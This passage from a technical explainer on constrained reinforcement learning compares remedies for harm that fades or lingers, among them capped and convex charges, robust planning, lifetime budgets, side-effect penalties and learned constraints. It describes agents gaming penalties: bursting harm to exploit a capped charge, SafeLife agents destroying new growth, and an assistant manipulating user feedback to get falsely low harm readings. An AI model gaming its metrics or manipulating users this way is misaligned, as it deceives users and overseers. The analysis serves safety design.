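In the example, each unit of stock above 3 causes 0.1 units of permanent damage, which adds a penalty of 0.1 points at every later step. If the damage will matter for T more steps, k should be 0.1·T. For T = 80, each four-unit burst adds 10.1 points, far more than the 2.4 points it saves on the capped charge. Two units every second step add nothing, because the stock peaks at 2.67, below the threshold of 3.

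The designer needs a good estimate of where damage begins. If it began at 2.5, those two-unit bursts would do damage without incurring the extra charge. T should also cover the whole time the user lives with the damage, even if the assistant is used for only a week. With T below 19, the four-unit bursts would again be worthwhile for the agent.

Even a steep convex charge may not lead to steady action if the reward favours bursts. In the earlier example with a reward of x², the steady schedule is never the best option, whatever the rate of the charge. The burst is best when the rate is below 0.66 points per unit of quadratic charge. Above that rate, both schedules lose points and the agent does best by doing nothing.

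### Planning for slower recovery

A designer who suspects that recovery is slower than ρ = 0.5 can be cautious and plan with a higher value. With ρ = 0.8, the steady assistant's stock settles at 5, and the bursting assistant's stock cycles through 6.78, 5.42, 4.34 and 3.47. Both stocks stay above 2, so the capped charge is 2 per step for each assistant and bursting no longer has an advantage.

This depends on the cap staying at 2. If the designer raised it to 5 to match the new steady level, the burst would again save 11%. Even with the old cap, longer cycles restore the saving. A burst of sixteen units every sixteenth step has an average charge of 1.66, because the stock falls below 2 near the end of the rest. If the true ρ is still 0.5, this schedule does almost four times as much permanent damage as the original bursts.

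Another problem is that extra harm adds nothing to the charge while the stock stays above the cap, so an assistant that does ten units at every step is charged the same 2 points as one that does one unit. A higher ρ works better with a linear charge, under which a unit of action adds 5 points in the long run instead of 2.

Robust planning is a more systematic version of the same idea. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with past data. The planner then chooses the policy with the best worst-case score. For a retention factor between 0.5 and 0.8, it solves

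max over π of [ min over ρ in [0.5, 0.8] of J_ρ(π) ]

where J_ρ(π) is the expected score of policy π if ρ is the true retention factor. In a robust CMDP, the policy must also stay within its cost budget for every ρ in the range.

With a single harm stock, a higher ρ gives a higher stock at every step. If the charge never falls as the stock rises and the reward does not depend on ρ, the worst case is therefore always ρ = 0.8, and the planner only has to consider that value.

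The robust planner can be too cautious. At ρ = 0.8, sending the four reminders together scores −2, so the planner sends none. If the user actually recovers at ρ = 0.5, the planner gives up 10 points every four hours. Sending breaks even at ρ = 0.78, so a test that lowered the top of the range from 0.8 to 0.75 would change the decision.

Worst-case planning protects only against the errors in the set. With ρ = 0.8, less than 0.1% of the harm remains after 32 steps of rest, but 7% remains in the earlier example with two speeds of recovery. A range of constant retention factors below 1 also leaves out permanent damage.

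### When the worst cases conflict

Robust CMDPs become harder when the model that is worst for the reward differs from the one that is worst for the constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns reward in the first state but must also spend enough time in the second. One action always keeps it in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability between 25% and 75%. A high probability is worst for the reward, while a low one is worst for the constraint.

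The paper's numerical version sets the requirement at 1, which no policy can reach with the given discount factor. But the difficulty also appears at a reachable level such as 0.1, where the best policy chooses the risky action about 42% of the time. No penalty rate leads the agent to that mixture because, whatever the rate, it does at least as well by always taking the action or never taking it. A designer who kept adjusting the rate could see the agent switch between taking the risky action too often and too rarely.

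With one harm stock, a high ρ is usually bad for everything, so the worst cases are the same. They could differ if fast fading lowered the reward, for example because users who calmed down quickly also forgot the reminders quickly.

The algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose does not use penalty rates. If the policy breaks a limit, training works to reduce that violation, and otherwise it works to increase the reward. They tried it on a 4 × 6 grid with a short path and a longer, safer one. They trained the agents on a surface where every move succeeded, then tested them on a slippery one. The robust agent learned the longer path, even though it lost 0.1 points for each extra step, while the ordinary agent learned the shortest path.

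The guarantee for this algorithm allows an error that grows with the largest difference between the models' predictions. Ma and colleagues measure this difference as in the safe-horizon formula described earlier, so if the software records the stock precisely, the permitted error reaches its maximum. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) gives a different method for adversarial dynamics and proves that the per-step shortfall in reward and the per-step violation of limits both shrink towards zero.

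### Budgets that never refill

A designer who does not trust any recovery model can do without one and set a lifetime budget:

Σ x(t) ≤ B

With B = 80, an assistant that does one unit of harm every step uses up its budget after 80 steps, and so does one that does four units every fourth step. The budget limits total harm however wrong the designer is about recovery, but it is linear in x, so bursts and steady action use it up equally fast.

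The damage an agent does with a budget of 80 units depends on how it spreads them out. Using them steadily does no permanent damage, using them in twenty bursts of four adds about 2.5 to m, and using them all at once would add 14.

A lifetime budget can discourage damaging bursts if it counts only the damaging part of the harm. For example, the designer could limit the sum of max(0, h − 3) to 5. Steady action would use none of this budget, and the bursting assistant would have to stop after three bursts. Permanent damage could never exceed 0.5. But the designer would again need to know the level of harm at which damage begins.

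The budget also has to cover the whole period over which harm occurs. In the standard CMDP, which Low and Kumar describe before replacing its budget with a learned limit, the budget covers one run of a task, so starting a new run in effect refills it. Many methods instead use a discounted budget, in which later harm counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, one unit of harm at step 500 uses 0.0066 units of budget, and a budget of 100 allows one unit of harm at every step forever.

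Privacy losses add up and never fade, so a linear budget with no refills is right for them, but useful activity has to stop once the budget is used up. With a lifetime ceiling of 8, a phone that sent one emoji report a day, at Apple's stated loss of 4 per report, would reach the ceiling in two days.

### Giving credit only for measured recovery

The designer can also keep the penalty from falling until a measurement shows that the harm has fallen. Between measurements, the software adds the harm from each new action to the last measured level and assumes no recovery.

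Suppose it measures the user's irritation at the end of every rest in the four-step example. If the true ρ is 0.5, the reading is 0.533. The next burst raises the recorded stock to 4.533, where it stays until the next reading. The capped charge averages 1.63 per step, so the burst still benefits from real recovery but saves less than before. If the true ρ is 0.8, the reading is 3.47 and the capped charge never falls below 2, so the burst saves nothing and the agent no longer gains from recovery that did not happen.

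This works only if the measurement tracks all of the harm, including any lost trust.

Relying on measurements also gives the agent a reason to influence them. Under a linear charge, a reading that is one unit too low saves the agent one point at every step until the next reading. An assistant could get a falsely low reading by asking for feedback just after doing something helpful, or by wording the request in a way that discourages complaints. More frequent readings reduce the gain from each false one but take more of the user's attention. It would be safer for someone other than the agent to choose the wording and pick the times at random.

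### Penalties for side effects

All the remedies so far require the designer to know which harm to count. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed penalties for side effects that no one had listed in advance. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The penalty should therefore be small for an action the agent can easily undo and large for breaking something irreplaceable.

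Attainable utility preservation is a related method. The designer picks a set of extra goals, and the agent pays whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. In Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could get on extra goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of extra goals and λ is the penalty rate. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty is small for easily reversible actions.

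In principle, such a penalty suits the four-step example because it would be small for irritation that fades and larger for permanent damage. But it would work only if the lost trust affected at least one of the extra goals. If the agent calculated Qᵢ with a model in which all harm fades, the penalty would also treat a damaging burst as reversible.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) includes a test that separates lasting harm from harm that heals. SafeLife is a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. In one task, the agent has to reach an exit by crossing either an area of green patterns or an area of yellow ones. Walking through the fragile green patterns usually destroys them. A safe agent should cross the yellow area, because the patterns there renew themselves at random and any sign of its visit soon disappears.

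The first agents did not learn this. Wainwright and Eckersley used a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and canceled it if the agent changed the cell back. Natural changes in the yellow patterns counted as side effects, so some agents destroyed new growth, or even its source, to return the board to its starting state. In the exit task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit and did not make them any safer.

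A penalty with a full refund has another weakness when the harm fades. If an assistant lost points when irritation rose and got them back when it fell, its net loss would be zero over every complete cycle, however large the burst. It would lose points overall only for lasting harm that the software could detect.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a wider search over penalty rates in SafeLife. Agents did not reliably choose the yellow patterns over the green at any rate. In a task where agents removed unwanted patterns, the exact rate hardly mattered until it reached about 0.35. Performance then fell quickly, and side effects dropped to near zero only after the agents had largely given up on the task.

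Turner and colleagues did better with a single extra goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. Only one of their four SafeLife tasks included self-renewing patterns. In that task, their agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. In another task, side effects fell by only a quarter. At high penalty rates, the agent stopped moving. They did not test the exit task, so their results don't show whether the agent would choose the patterns that recover.

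### Learning limits from labelled histories

Researchers have since tried to learn the limit itself from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. The robot experiments by Low and Kumar, described earlier, used a neural network that processes a history one step at a time. At each step, it estimates the probability that the behaviour is safe given what came before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the estimated probability that the whole history is safe.

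Under this definition, a history is safe only if every stretch within it is safe. A long rest cannot make up for an unsafe burst, so the definition works more like a peak limit than a budget. But training only requires a given share of histories to be safe. The target in these experiments was 90%, so one history in ten could contain a damaging burst.

For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 histories from an agent learning without any safety limit. The network classified 97–99% of them correctly, and agents trained with it learned reasonably good policies that met the safety target. A version of the algorithm that calculated the penalty rate more directly set it too low and missed the target in all the robot tasks.

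A program supplied the labels by checking only the last 20 or 50 steps, so it could miss harm that fades slowly. In the two-speed example, about 60% of the slow part of the harm remains 50 steps after a burst, when the burst would just have dropped out of the 50-step window. People who saw only short clips could make a similar mistake.

The training data can also have gaps. If the unrestricted agent never tried long rests followed by large bursts, the network would have to extrapolate to predict whether they were safe.

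### Learning limits from comparisons

It may be easier for people to say which of two histories is worse than to put a number on the harm. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost from such comparisons, along with a label of safe or unsafe for each history. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring history A to history B is

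1 / (1 + e^(C(A) − C(B)))

where C is the total cost of a history. A model can learn the correct order from comparisons and still get the size of the costs wrong. This matters for a budget because the budget limits the average cost. If a few histories are disastrous, perhaps because one collision leads to several more, underestimating them makes the average look too low.

Agents trained with the standard model exceeded the true limit in five of six simulated robot tasks. In the hardest navigation task, their average cost was 50.8, above the limit of 40.

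Li and colleagues changed the training so that unsafe histories had to score well above the safety threshold instead of just above it. Average costs then stayed within the limit in all six tasks, including the hardest, where the average was 37.5. In that task, the model trained this way classified 80% of histories correctly, compared with 82% for the standard model. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the standard model, which exceeded the cost limit.

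The stricter training usually reduced the reward. In a box-pushing task, the agent earned 3.2 points instead of 4.1. The size of the safety margin also needed tuning, and doubling it made agents too cautious.

Collecting new labels during training also helped. In one task with a cost limit of 20, the average cost was 22.7 when all the labels were collected in advance, and 18.5 when 2,000 of the 20,000 were held back for the agent's new behaviour. An agent that learns to burst may behave quite differently from the agents in the original data, so labelling its new behaviour is probably worth the effort.

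These results depend on unusually good labels. In the robot and driving tasks, a program with access to the true cost made every comparison, and the method assumes that labels contain no errors. Only a preliminary experiment with a small language model used human preferences. The learned cost also does not depend on history unless the state includes the harm stock. Like any method based on labels, this one would miss damage that the labeller could not see.

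### Choosing a remedy

These remedies correct different errors, so a designer may need more than one. In the four-step example, a linear charge removes the saving from bursts, and a peak limit of 3 prevents the permanent damage. If the tests leave doubt about ρ, the designer can calculate both the charge and the limit using its highest plausible value. A lifetime budget can also limit harm that no one has measured.

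| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error it leaves | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak limit | Damage from high peaks | Wrong ρ, or damage that begins below the limit | Rules out useful bursts |
| Convex charge | Savings from a charge that levels off | Wrong ρ, or a reward that strongly favours bursts | Overcharges harm that really levels off |
| Planning with the worst plausible ρ | Recovery slower than expected | Permanent damage, or a badly shaped charge | Gives up useful actions when recovery is fast |
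| Lifetime budget on x | Total harm that grows without limit | Damage that depends on timing | Useful activity eventually stops |
| Credit for measured recovery | Credit for recovery that did not happen | Harm that the measurement misses | Measurement effort, and a reason to influence readings |
| Side-effect penalty | Lasting effects that no one listed | Effects outside the agent's model or extra goals | Agents may stop acting |
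| Limit learned from labelled histories | Unsafe patterns that are hard to write as a rule | Slow or invisible harm, and behaviour missing from the data | Many labelled histories |
| Limit learned from comparisons | Costs that people can rank but not measure | Invisible harm, labelling errors and missing history | Many comparisons, and often some reward |
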